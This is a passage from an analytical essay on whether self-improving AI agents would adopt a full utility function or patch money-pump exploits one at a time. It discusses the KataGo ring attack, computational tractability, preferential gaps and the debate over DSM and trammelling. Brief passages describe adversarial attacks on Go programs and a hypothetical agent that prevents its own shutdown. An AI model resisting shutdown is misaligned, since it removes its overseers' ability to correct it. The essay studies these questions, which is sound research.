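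Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The model leaves out this cost because the trader bears it. Suppose an agent searches for its exploits before a trader finds them, and the same ratio applies. With p = 1, each round costs it 18 for the search and 1 for the patch, compared with 4 if it waits for someone to exploit it. Searching in advance would reduce its total cost only if the average loss were above 18. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to consider every vulnerability it might have, but at these costs it would often do better to wait, unless one of those vulnerabilities could ruin it.

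In the experiments, the adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. A trader may lack that advantage, because an agent that patches itself after its first loss does not allow thousands of attempts. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while its attackers are still learning. These would give less protection to an AI system that anyone can download, because an adversary could practise on a private copy and then use the exploit on the original.

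Once someone has found an exploit, others can use it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also sometimes works against other programs. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

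The history of the ring attack partly supports both sides of the argument about L. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer recalled that the weakness first came to light around 2020 or 2021, and that he had found the same misjudgment in other Go programs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited it until their own work in 2022. The weakness therefore did KataGo no harm for at least a year, which is consistent with Bales's argument. Then one group went looking for weaknesses, and soon people were using the attack against several of the best Go programs. It had not gone away by August 2026, when the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), that people can beat top Go programs by playing deliberately foolish moves, even after giving them nine stones.

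Researchers have found similar weaknesses outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers froze programs that play the fighting game Street Fighter and trained an opponent to exploit each one. They concluded that existing methods of training programs against each other have difficulty producing strategies that such an opponent can't exploit.

Attackers can target the patch itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, attackers were shifting to the new defence. The researchers ran the contest only once for each machine, so it is hard to say how often attackers would do this. KataGo's developers have also had to repair their own safeguards. According to the release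 notes in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), they added an option in April 2025 to make the program search properly when a pass would end the game. In June, they fixed a search fault caused by some of the program's passing options.

### Weaknesses that a utility function leaves in place

KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and its search uses those estimates to choose a move. This is roughly what an expected utility maximizer would do if it gave a win a utility of 1 and a loss a utility of 0. KataGo's preferences between winning and losing already had no gaps or cycles, so giving it a full utility function would not have stopped the ring attack.

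KataGo lost to the ring attack because it misjudged its chances of winning. In those games, it typically put its chances above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. Because the attack relies on a false belief, it is not a money pump. The attack shows how hard it can be to find and fix hidden weaknesses one at a time, but not how many exploits an agent's preferences contain. Preferences may be easier to repair, since a rule such as DSM provably blocks a whole class of pumps and there is no comparable proof for KataGo.

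Suppose that in the model only eight of the agent's 20 exploits depend on its preferences, and the other 12 depend on false beliefs. Converting to a full utility function costs 150 and closes only the first eight. With g = 1 and b = 0.2, patching the other 12 costs another 12 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 60, for a total of 210. Patching all 20 would cost 100. The cost of conversion should therefore be compared with the 40 needed to patch the eight preference-based exploits, not with the 100 needed to patch all 20.

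Bales also points out that people who want to take advantage of an agent seldom use money pumps. Fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than the people they trade with, and states make demands backed by the threat of force. These methods all work on an agent that maximizes expected utility. A swindler who finds no cycle in an agent's preferences can lie to it instead, so closing every money pump may save the agent less than the pumps would have cost it.

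Bales accepts that immunity to money pumps still has some value, because not every exploiter will switch to another method. But he suggests that an AI system might get many of the benefits with less effort by behaving like an expected utility maximizer only where others are most likely to exploit it, for example in its dealings with humans. The system or its designers would have to predict where exploitation is likely. That prediction can quickly become outdated, as happened when the ring attack went from a known curiosity to a practical way of beating the best Go programs within about two years.

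## The cost of converting to a utility function

The model's price of 150 for full conversion was arbitrary. A real agent would do part of the work once, when it determines its utilities, and part at every later choice, when it uses them. It might also give up things it values, knowingly or by mistake. Omohundro's claim that a utility function takes few resources to represent covers only storing the numbers.

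### Computing the best action

Omohundro himself estimated in 2013 how much computation exact maximization takes. His agent receives an input and chooses an action at each of N time steps, and its utility function assigns a number to every possible series of inputs. With S possible inputs and A possible actions at each step, the straightforward method takes on the order of

N · Sᴺ · Aᴺ

steps of computation, because the agent considers every series of inputs together with every series of actions.

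| Inputs (S) | Actions (A) | Time steps (N) | Steps of computation | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | about 295,000 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10²¹ | about 32,000 years |

Because exact maximization takes so much computation, Omohundro expects systems to be "rationally shaped", meaning that they come as close to it as their computing resources allow. As systems gain resources, he expects them to progress from simple reflexes through learning, memory and deliberation to self-improvement, and only then to full rationality. He argues that powerful rationally shaped systems will still have the drives he predicts. Even if he is right, they may not be immune to money pumps, since a system that only approximates maximization can choose A over B one time and B over A the next.

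Some utility functions allow much faster methods. If the utility of a series is the sum of the rewards at each time step, and each input depends only on the previous input and action, the agent can work backwards from the last time step. This takes roughly N · S² · A operations, which for ten time steps is 10,000 instead of 10²¹. But the method doesn't work for an agent that cares how events fit together, such as a novelist who wants the last chapter to suit the first.

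The same difficulty arises in shopping. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) points out that ten goods make 1,024 possible baskets, and that completeness requires the shopper to compare them all. That means comparing 523,776 pairs. (The paper gives a figure of up to 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties.) Twenty goods make over a million baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

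A shopper can avoid ranking baskets by giving each good a value and adding up the values, but finding the best basket can still be hard. Bossaerts and colleagues give the example of a backpacker who can carry a weight of up to 265 and has ten items to choose from, listed here in order of value per unit of weight.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
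| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

A quick rule is to go down the list and take whatever still fits. The backpacker takes the first five items, worth 322, and has no room for any others. The best load is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. A computer can check all 1,024 loads instantly, but every extra item doubles their number, and the problem is NP-hard. People struggle with it even when the numbers are small. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, about 77% of participants found the best load when the quick rule would also have found it, but only about 7% did when they had to pick four items correctly before the rule could complete the load.

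An as-if maximizer faces the same problem. If it always picks the best load, it must have found that load somehow. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) consider several ways round this in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. Unconscious calculation doesn't help, because it is still calculation. Evolution could have worked out some answers in advance, but not for the endless variety of new situations people meet.

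### Settling for an approximation

Bales replies that maximization becomes tractable if the agent uses a coarse description of the world. For example, reducing ten inputs and ten actions to three of each cuts the five-step problem from 50 billion steps to about 295,000. But the agent then ignores differences that may matter, and a trader can exploit them. If the agent rounds every price to the nearest £10, it treats a £1 fee as zero and may pay it repeatedly.

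Bales also suggests that an agent could approximate the best choice and still behave much like an expected utility maximizer. This works for the backpacker, since fast methods can get within any chosen margin of the best load, such as 1%. But van Rooij and colleagues report that many NP-hard problems are just as hard to approximate. Working out probabilities in a large network of connected events is one example, and an agent needs probabilities to calculate expected utility. Whether conversion is computationally feasible therefore depends on the utility function and the environment.

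An agent can also make maximization easier by adopting a simpler utility function. Camara (2021) proved in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that if an agent's choices fit expected utility theory and a fast method can produce them, the agent behaves as if it used a form of choice bracketing, which means making decisions separately instead of weighing them all together. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth £40 to someone and a single shoe is worth nothing. If they value each shoe separately at £20, they will pay £15 for a left shoe without a matching right one. They could easily treat two shoes as one item, but this gets much harder when thousands of goods affect each other's value.

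Camara also proved that an agent with limited computing power can do better by its own objective by using rules that violate expected utility theory. For many utility functions, the only fast methods that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result are ones that violate the theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this to AI systems, which might have to give up even approximate success at what they originally valued in order to satisfy the axioms. This is a more serious objection than the time exact maximization takes, because an agent that adopted a simpler function to save computation might become immune to every money pump and still get less of what it wanted than before.

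Another approach is to subtract the value of the computation an agent uses from what it earns. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the agent picks the program with the highest expected utility after accounting for each program's complexity. If an exact program earns 100 but uses computation worth 30, and a quick one earns 90 and uses 5, the agent should run the quick one. But the agent now has to compare programs, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, discuss the objection that accounting for computation makes the problem even harder.

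### Preferences that the new version will not share

Bales points out that when an agent gives up a strict preference to break a cycle, its later self will spend resources on things the present agent doesn't want. In the £3 example, the converted agent values A at 1, C at 0 and each pound at 0.01, so it will pay up to £100 to swap C for A. But the original agent prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying £100 to make things worse. The original pump would have to run for more than 33 rounds to take £100.

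A patch that reverses the same preference also has this cost, since the patched agent will pay £1 to swap C for A. The cost is larger after conversion only because of the utilities in the example. If A were worth 0.02 and C nothing, the converted agent would pay no more than £2. An agent that expects to regret the change can choose utilities that are close together, but its later self will then also pay less for the trades the agent still wants it to make.

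Bales notes that the argument assumes the agent cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about or benefits from them. A stamp collector who cares only about his own collection need not care what his successor collects. This exception is less useful to an agent that modifies itself, because the new version will take over the same collection.

If an agent fills a preferential gap with utilities that agree with every strict preference it already has, its later self will never act against one of those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that many decision theorists don't require complete preferences, only preferences that the agent could complete without contradiction. But some gaps serve a purpose. Thornley hopes to build AI systems with preferential gaps between earlier and later shutdown, and a system that filled them might gain a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

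Other gaps exist because the agent hasn't worked out what an option is worth. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) models an agent that can place a complicated gamble only between a simple lower bound and a simple upper bound. Suppose the bounds are £40 and £60. The agent prefers the gamble to £35 and prefers £65 to the gamble, but can't rank it against £50. It could fill this gap with little effort by always valuing such gambles at their lower bound, which the paper calls cautious, or at their upper bound, which it calls reckless. If the gamble is worth £55, a cautious agent will take £50 instead and lose £5, when it could have left the choice open until it knew more.

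### Omissions that are hard to correct

Armstrong objects to conversion because an expected utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand itself may not know what it has left out, and may lose it permanently.

Suppose the agent in the example also likes its garden, which nobody has ever offered to buy. When the agent writes down its utilities, it lists A, B, C and money but forgets the garden. A builder then offers £1 to pave the garden over, and the converted agent accepts. A patched agent might have forgotten the garden too, but it still has the preferences it didn't patch, so it can remember that it wants the garden when the builder makes the offer.

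Conversion also makes such mistakes harder to correct. If Omohundro is right that a rational system protects its utility function, it will protect a function that omits something just as firmly. The converted agent has no reason to add the garden back, because its new utility function gives the garden no value. Armstrong expects the danger to increase as the agent improves itself, since a more capable maximizer will find more ways to trade away what its function leaves out.

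These risks give the agent a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that converting now would make the agent lose something worth 1,000, and that a year of observing its own choices would halve that chance. Waiting would reduce its expected loss by 50. In the model, patching all eight of the agent's preference-based exploits costs 40, so waiting is worthwhile even if traders find every exploit during the year. Competition between traders may also make waiting safer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by the economists Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

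Armstrong's objection is weaker against an agent that knows what it values. If its utility function gives the garden its proper weight, the agent will refuse the builder's £1. An uncertain agent could allow for its ignorance by giving some value to things it hasn't considered. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the garden is worth £1,000 to it, it will refuse any offer below £50. But this helps only if the agent thinks of the garden, or has a general rule against irreversible changes. Such a rule would also prevent some changes the agent had good reason to make.

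### The danger from a successor

Salib argues that an AI system has reason not to build an improved version of itself if it can't align that version with its own goals. One of his examples is a system whose makers rewarded it for producing paper clips, and that came to value bending metal into clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, but the original system wanted the metal for bending. If they compete for the metal, the successor will probably win.

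The danger is smaller for an agent that changes only its preferences, because it does not create a more capable rival. If its preferences are already listed explicitly, it can also check the new utilities against the list before adopting them.

The argument is stronger if the agent can't read its own preferences. Salib notes that current training methods spread a system's goals across billions of parameters, in a form that neither people nor the system can easily interpret. Such a system can't simply copy its preferences into a utility function. It could train a function to predict its own choices, but the function might be accurate only in situations like those it was trained on.

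Salib describes an experiment in which a program learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which required a key, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, where it collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys, which were a good guide to reward only while they were scarce.

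Some of Salib's critics suggest that a system could improve itself in small steps and keep backups. But a backup is little use if the new version has different goals and won't restore it. Small steps are more promising, and they are a reason to prefer local patches. Further training to reverse one preference might also change others, but the agent would still have most of its old preferences and could use them to judge the result.

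### Other uses for the same effort

Bales also counts the opportunity cost of conversion, since the same effort could make the agent better at something else, such as reasoning about financial markets. In the model, an agent could spend 150 on conversion to close the eight exploits that depend on its preferences. It could instead patch them one at a time for 40, leaving 110 for learning to spot the false beliefs behind the other 12. Bales accepts that this opportunity cost would disappear for an agent with enough resources to do everything.

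Consistent choices don't guarantee fast learning. Bossaerts and colleagues imagine a backpacker who initially gives each item a 50% chance of belonging in the best load, then tries random loads and adjusts those beliefs. The backpacker can stay consistent throughout and still learn much more slowly than someone who uses a good search method. Bossaerts and colleagues suggest that when survival depends on adapting quickly, learning speed should probably come before consistency.

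Improving its knowledge also exposes the agent to less of the danger that Armstrong and Salib describe, provided the learning doesn't change its goals. An agent that learns a stamp is a forgery can still want the same stamps as before.

### What conversion saves

Patching takes computation too, and Rich and colleagues give the best evidence that it can take a great deal. They asked how hard it is for evolution to find a mind that chooses well enough, on average, across a given set of situations. If the mind must consist of quick rules that use only a little of the available information, the search is NP-hard. If it is a classical maximizer, evolution has much less to find, because one short program can try every action and pick the best in any situation, but that program takes far too long to run.

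This result supports Omohundro's view that a utility function is a simple design, but it leaves out much of the work of converting to one. Rich and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a score for every action in every situation, whereas a converting agent has to work out what it values. They also look for a whole set of rules that meets a fixed standard. An agent that patches one loss at a time has an easier task, because it doesn't try to handle situations it hasn't met.

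Once an agent has its utilities, it can reuse them whenever circumstances change. Suppose it learns that B has a 20% chance of being a worthless forgery. B's expected utility falls from 0.75 to 0.6, so the agent will now pay up to £40, rather than £25, to swap B for A. It can reprice every gamble involving B in the same way. An agent without utilities has to compare the possible forgery with each alternative.

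Planning can also take less computation after conversion. An agent that follows DSM chooses between plans for a whole series of offers. If it can swap or refuse at each of 20 offers, it has 1,048,576 plans to list. A converted agent can work backwards from the last offer if its utilities for goods and money add up. With three goods, it has to consider only 60 combinations of an offer and the good it holds, and it doesn't need to remember what it has turned down.

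These savings could eventually offset the higher initial cost of conversion, which in the model is 110 more than the cost of patching the eight preference-based exploits. If conversion saves 0.1 per decision, it makes up the difference after 1,100 decisions. But if maximizing expected utility costs 0.1 more per decision than using the agent's old rules, patching is 220 cheaper after 1,100 decisions.

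### Converting only part of the agent

An agent could make the conversion less demanding by maximizing expected utility only where exploitation is likely or, as Bales also suggests, only in the situations it is most likely to encounter. Van Rooij and colleagues show that this can make computation easier, because a problem that is intractable in general may become tractable when its inputs stay within a limited range. Outside that range, the agent's choices may be very different from a maximizer's.

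Training might partly convert an agent without anyone planning it. Bales notes that developers apply pressure to a system in its training environment, so it may come close to maximizing expected utility in similar situations but not elsewhere.

Converting only some of an agent's preferences to a utility function can create a new exploit, because the converted preferences may conflict with the rest. Suppose the agent uses its utility function with humans but keeps its old preferences with other AI systems. It holds A, and an AI trader charges it £1 to swap A for C. A human partner then charges it £99 to swap back, which it accepts because it will pay up to £100. If it doesn't foresee the second offer, it loses £100 a round, compared with £3 before the conversion.

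The agent can prevent this by grouping its preferences by goods instead of by trading partners. If it uses the same utilities for A, B and C with everyone, the two traders can't profit from differences in how it trades with each of them. But it has to check how those goods compare with everything else. If it now prefers A to C, but still prefers C to a painting and the painting to A, it has a new cycle.

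Partial conversion is a local patch, because it closes a class of exploits and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. It is an unusually large patch, and it has most of the drawbacks of full conversion for the goods it covers. The agent must fill gaps in its preferences about those goods, overrule some cyclic preferences and put a value on every gamble. It avoids this work for goods that nobody is likely to use against it, and it keeps its old preferences about everything else, including any it has not yet noticed.

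## Whether accumulated patches amount to a utility function

An agent that keeps patching its preferences may end up making the same choices as one that adopted a full utility function at the start, in which case patching only spreads the work of conversion over time. But it may also stop well short of a utility function, because an agent can remove every cycle from its preferences without filling any of the gaps in them.

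### Rankings that fit an agent's preferences

An agent that has removed every cycle containing a strict preference has Suzumura consistent preferences. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences have this property if and only if they have an ordering extension, meaning a complete and transitive ranking of all the options that keeps every comparison the agent already makes and keeps its strict preferences strict. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, note that the same property is necessary and sufficient for avoiding one kind of money pump, in which the agent finds each new item at least as good as the one it gives up, yet ends with something worse than it had at the start. So an agent is safe from this pump if and only if its preferences have an ordering extension.

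An agent can also make cyclic preferences consistent with a formula from Bossert and colleagues, which gives the smallest consistent set of comparisons that contains the original ones. The formula adds the reverse of every comparison that lies on a cycle, which turns strict preferences into indifference. In the £3 pump, the agent would become indifferent between A, B and C. But if it applies the formula to goods and money together, the cycle includes its preference for A over A less £3, so it is safe from the pump only because it becomes indifferent to losing the £3 as well.

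An agent that can't compare some of its options has more than one ordering extension, meaning a full ranking that preserves its existing preferences. Andrikopoulos (2017) starts from a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. It implies that if a partial order leaves two options incomparable, one extension ranks the first above the second and another ranks the second above the first. Suppose someone ranks five accounting jobs by pay and five music jobs by pay, but can't compare any accounting job with any music job. There are 252 ways to merge the two lists without ties. Removing cycles doesn't narrow these down, because the person's preferences contain no cycles.

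Even a complete ranking may not fit expected utility theory. The agent with two subagents who weigh love and money differently could fill the gaps in its preferences by valuing every option at the lower of their two scores. It could then rank every job and every gamble. If the subagents score job A at 6 and 4 and job B at 4 and 6, the agent values both jobs at 4. But each subagent scores a fair coin toss between A and B at 5, so the agent values the toss at 5 and prefers it to either job. An expected utility maximizer that was indifferent between A and B would also be indifferent between the toss and either job.

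If the agent keeps its gaps, gambles raise another problem. Suppose both subagents score a third job, D, at 4.8. Both prefer the coin toss to D, but they disagree about how A and B each compare with D. The agent therefore prefers the toss to D although it doesn't prefer either outcome of the toss to D. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes ruling this out with the axiom that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both this axiom and independence, and it recommends giving up independence.

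An expected utility maximizer satisfies both, which is some reason to fill the gaps. But an agent that violates the new axiom need not lose anything. It could take the toss and then swap whichever job it won for D, but DSM forbids this because keeping the job was a better plan.

### Subagents that agree to stop using their vetoes

John Wentworth once thought that an agent could keep the gaps in its preferences without being worse off. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue instead that an agent whose subagents can veto trades will do better, by its original preferences, if the subagents agree to give up some of their vetoes.

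In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. They get three chances to swap it for another, chosen at random, and swap only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Before the offers begin, John could agree to drop his veto if David drops his. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

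The agreement might be bad for David if pepperoni were offered much more often than anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when John and David sign, which decides whether each gives up his veto. The probabilities are set so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. The only effect is then to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both of them like.

To see how much they gain, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage.

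| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/64 | 14/64 | 9/64 | 37/64 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 1/64 | 19/64 | 7/64 | 37/64 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John drops his; David drops his with probability 2/3 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 9/64 | 37/64 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete, and argue that they are unstable because the agent can always gain by filling some of the gaps. If no such trio exists, a utility function can represent the preferences. In the example, David has a one-in-three chance of keeping his veto, which leaves a gap between pepperoni and anchovy. But both now rank above mushroom and below sausage,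 so a utility function can assign them the same value.

However, that function only ranks the toppings, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not lead to expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several other gaps in the argument. John and David look ahead when they sign but never while they are trading. They may also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no probabilities that suit them both. One reader added that the trades must be reversible and frequent. John and David would each veto a swap that saved the other's life but ended his own, and no later trade could compensate him for losing that veto.

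Thornley's main reply is that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need a contract. The Caprice Rule already rules out using both vetoes, because dropping them gives David 3.25 and John 3.34, instead of 3.23 each. Thornley also argues that a short-sighted agent can gain from commitments even if its preferences are complete. For example, if many vegetarians want to trade sausage pizza for mushroom, the agent should commit to accepting a mushroom pizza it likes less than its current one. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from planning. But an agent that gets this benefit from the Caprice Rule may still make the same trades the contract would have produced.

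### Pressure from inside and outside the agent

Grace (2021) argues more generally for convergence in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so both the agent and its makers have a reason to reform those preferences, and more consistent agents have an advantage in competition.

Her example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for what cost $5 at the start. If the assistant wants a good membership and wants its user to have money, but weighs these differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

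Grace expects an agent's preferences after such a reform to resemble the ones it had before. For example, an agent with no firm view on whether to buy a red ball at prices between 10 and 15 blue balls might buy one at 14 and sell it at 11, losing three blue balls. Grace thinks the agent is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to develop a desire for some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls.

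However, the agent could also avoid that loss by remembering what it had given up. Grace describes a pressure to stop wasting blue balls, which the agent can relieve by filling the gap in its preferences or by following a rule such as DSM. An agent with cyclic preferences has less choice, because it has to change a preference or keep acting against one.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She notes that people still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years, but warns against inferring too much from this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took human evolution and culture that long. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the position as saying there is some pressure towards coherence, which isn't enough to show that advanced AI must be coherent.

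### Whether a choice rule creates new preferences

A rule meant to preserve the gaps in an agent's preferences might fill them. Suppose the agent with two subagents turns down A+, which they score at 6.6 and 4.4, and takes B. A trader then offers it A in exchange for B. Under Thornley's rule the agent must keep B, because A is worse than the A+ it turned down. On a behavioural reading, it now prefers B to A. One of Thornley's critics called the agent "lazy" in the programmer's sense, because it fills each gap only when it has to.

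Thornley replies that a preference may require more than reliable choice. A preference for B over A could also make the agent take any opportunity to shift probability from A to B, and his rule doesn't require this. Suppose that after turning down A+, the agent has to choose between two tickets:

- Ticket 1 gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, and is worth 5.2 and 4.8 to the two subagents.
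- Ticket 2 gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, and is worth 4.8 and 5.2.

Neither ticket is worse than A+ for both subagents, so the agent can take either.

This defence weakens if the agent could have randomized at the start. It could have kept A+ with 40% probability, and otherwise given it up and taken ticket 2. That plan is worth 5.52 to one subagent and 4.88 to the other, so both prefer it to ticket 1. If the agent counts this plan among those it has turned down, it must take ticket 2, just as it would if it preferred B to A.

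Thornley accepts that the rule can gradually complete an agent's preferences, but only once the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices. Depending on the details, that might take a very long time or never happen.

### Petersen's limits on trammelling

Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that DSM will never fill all of an agent's gaps. He calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices reduce the options that the agent's preferences permit. His argument relies on Bradley's distinction between what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose.

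Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict which it will reach. But it could just as well have set off the other way, so walking to the hay doesn't show that it prefers hay to water. Petersen and Eric Chen, who wrote this part of the argument with him, conclude that no trammelling occurs when an agent knows what choices it may face, because it picks a whole plan at the start and later choices only carry out that plan.

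This argument doesn't apply to an agent that faces a choice it had never considered. Petersen proves two kinds of result about such agents, both for cases without chance events.

If the unexpected choice involves no new options, no trammelling occurs. Suppose the graduate thinks she must choose permanently between accounting and music. She chooses music, then learns that she can change her mind. Both jobs were acceptable at the start and both still are, so she can still take either.

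New options can produce trammelling. If the graduate has chosen music and the recruiter unexpectedly offers the accounting job at £1 less, she has to stay with music, although she can't compare the two. Petersen proves a limit on this trammelling. He divides the options into comparability classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, and shows that the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

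For example, suppose there are three careers with four jobs in each, and the agent can compare jobs only within a career. Of the 66 pairs of jobs, 48 have a gap between them. The theorem guarantees that the agent can choose freely among the three careers' best jobs, which preserves three of those gaps. It doesn't guarantee the other 45, but they matter little to an agent that can have the best job in any career.

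The theorem requires comparability to be transitive, which is a demanding condition. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange can still compare each of them with poison, so comparability doesn't divide the three into separate classes. John and David's pizza preferences fail this condition for the same reason, since both rank cheese last. Petersen has a simpler result that does apply here. If the only available options are mutually incomparable, and the agent has never known of anything better than any of them, it can choose freely. This lets the agent keep the gap between the apple and the orange, but it doesn't show how many gaps will remain in general.

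### Choosing the trade-offs at the start

Wentworth replied that Petersen had removed the problem only by definition. In his view, a DSM agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. He thinks it matters little that the agent could have picked another plan. If the agent can't compare a future where someone presses its shutdown button with one where nobody does, it might choose the second and then prevent anyone from pressing the button.

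Petersen answered that a choice between plans is no different from any other choice. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ the next time it faces the same three options, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B. He agreed that DSM alone wouldn't make an agent safe to shut down, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements for that purpose.

The pizza example supports Wentworth's reply more strongly than the mule example does. On a single evening, the Caprice Rule lets the agent use either David's own ranking, which is worth 3.44 to David and 2.97 to John, or John's, which is worth 3.06 to David and 3.44 to John. If the agent plans many evenings together and alternates between the two rankings, David averages 3.25 and John 3.20. Using the contract's ranking every evening would still give David an average of 3.25 but would raise John's to 3.34, so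 the rule forbids alternating.

More generally, suppose an agent has a finite number of plans, can randomize between them, and judges each by its expected utility for every subagent. If no plan is better than the chosen one for some subagent without being worse for another, the chosen plan maximizes some weighted average of the subagents' utilities. If such an agent completely foresees a series of choices, it acts as if it had picked its weights at the start, which is close to what Wentworth claimed. Petersen is still right that the agent would have accepted other weights.

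The result doesn't hold for every agent with gaps. If the agent with the two subagents can't randomize and has to choose between A, B and D, DSM permits D, because neither A nor B is better than D for both subagents. But any weighted average of the two scores ranks A or B above D. An agent that keeps meeting options it hadn't foreseen also can't settle all its choices with one plan.

People may do something similar with prices. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that incomplete preferences can explain "coherent arbitrariness", in which a person sets the first price almost arbitrarily and keeps later prices consistent with it. On this account, someone who saw only the later prices could easily conclude that the person had known all along what the goods were worth.

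An observer can still detect the remaining gaps in the agent's preferences by making small improvements to the options, provided that the agent faces the same first choice several times with no memory of the other trials. This is hard to arrange with an animal but easy with a program, because its developers can restart it. Records of ordinary choices are harder to interpret. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard when the researcher can't choose which sets of options to observe.

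One commenter on LessWrong argued that none of this matters much in practice, because anyone who can build a DSM agent could just as easily build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which would need no special rule and would often be simpler. This is plausible if the builder doesn't need the gaps, since an agent with a complete ranking doesn't have to remember what it has turned down. But the builder would have to choose a ranking, which for the ten jobs means picking one of 252. And if the builder wanted the agent specifically for a gap between earlier and later shutdown, the simpler agent would lack that gap.

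### Three things that convergence could mean

The claim that patched agents will end up with a utility function may mean that a utility function can describe the agents' behaviour, that their preferences become and stay complete, or that they contain an explicit utility function. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others.

A utility function can describe any agent at all if it applies to whole histories. Rohin Shah gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define

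U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and nothing it could do would score more. Shah applies this to a robot that only twitches. It also applies to the agent in the £3 pump, which scores 1 each time it pays. If this counts as having a utility function, the agent had one before it made a single patch. Such a function is also useless for predicting what an advanced system will do, which is Bales's purpose, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do.

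The description has more content if the function applies only to what the agent finally owns, since no such function fits the agent in the £3 pump. Grace also replies to Shah that an agent's preferences are more than its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a twitching robot with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even if some utility function fits all its twitches.

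| Agent | Some function over whole histories fits | Complete preferences | Explicit utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
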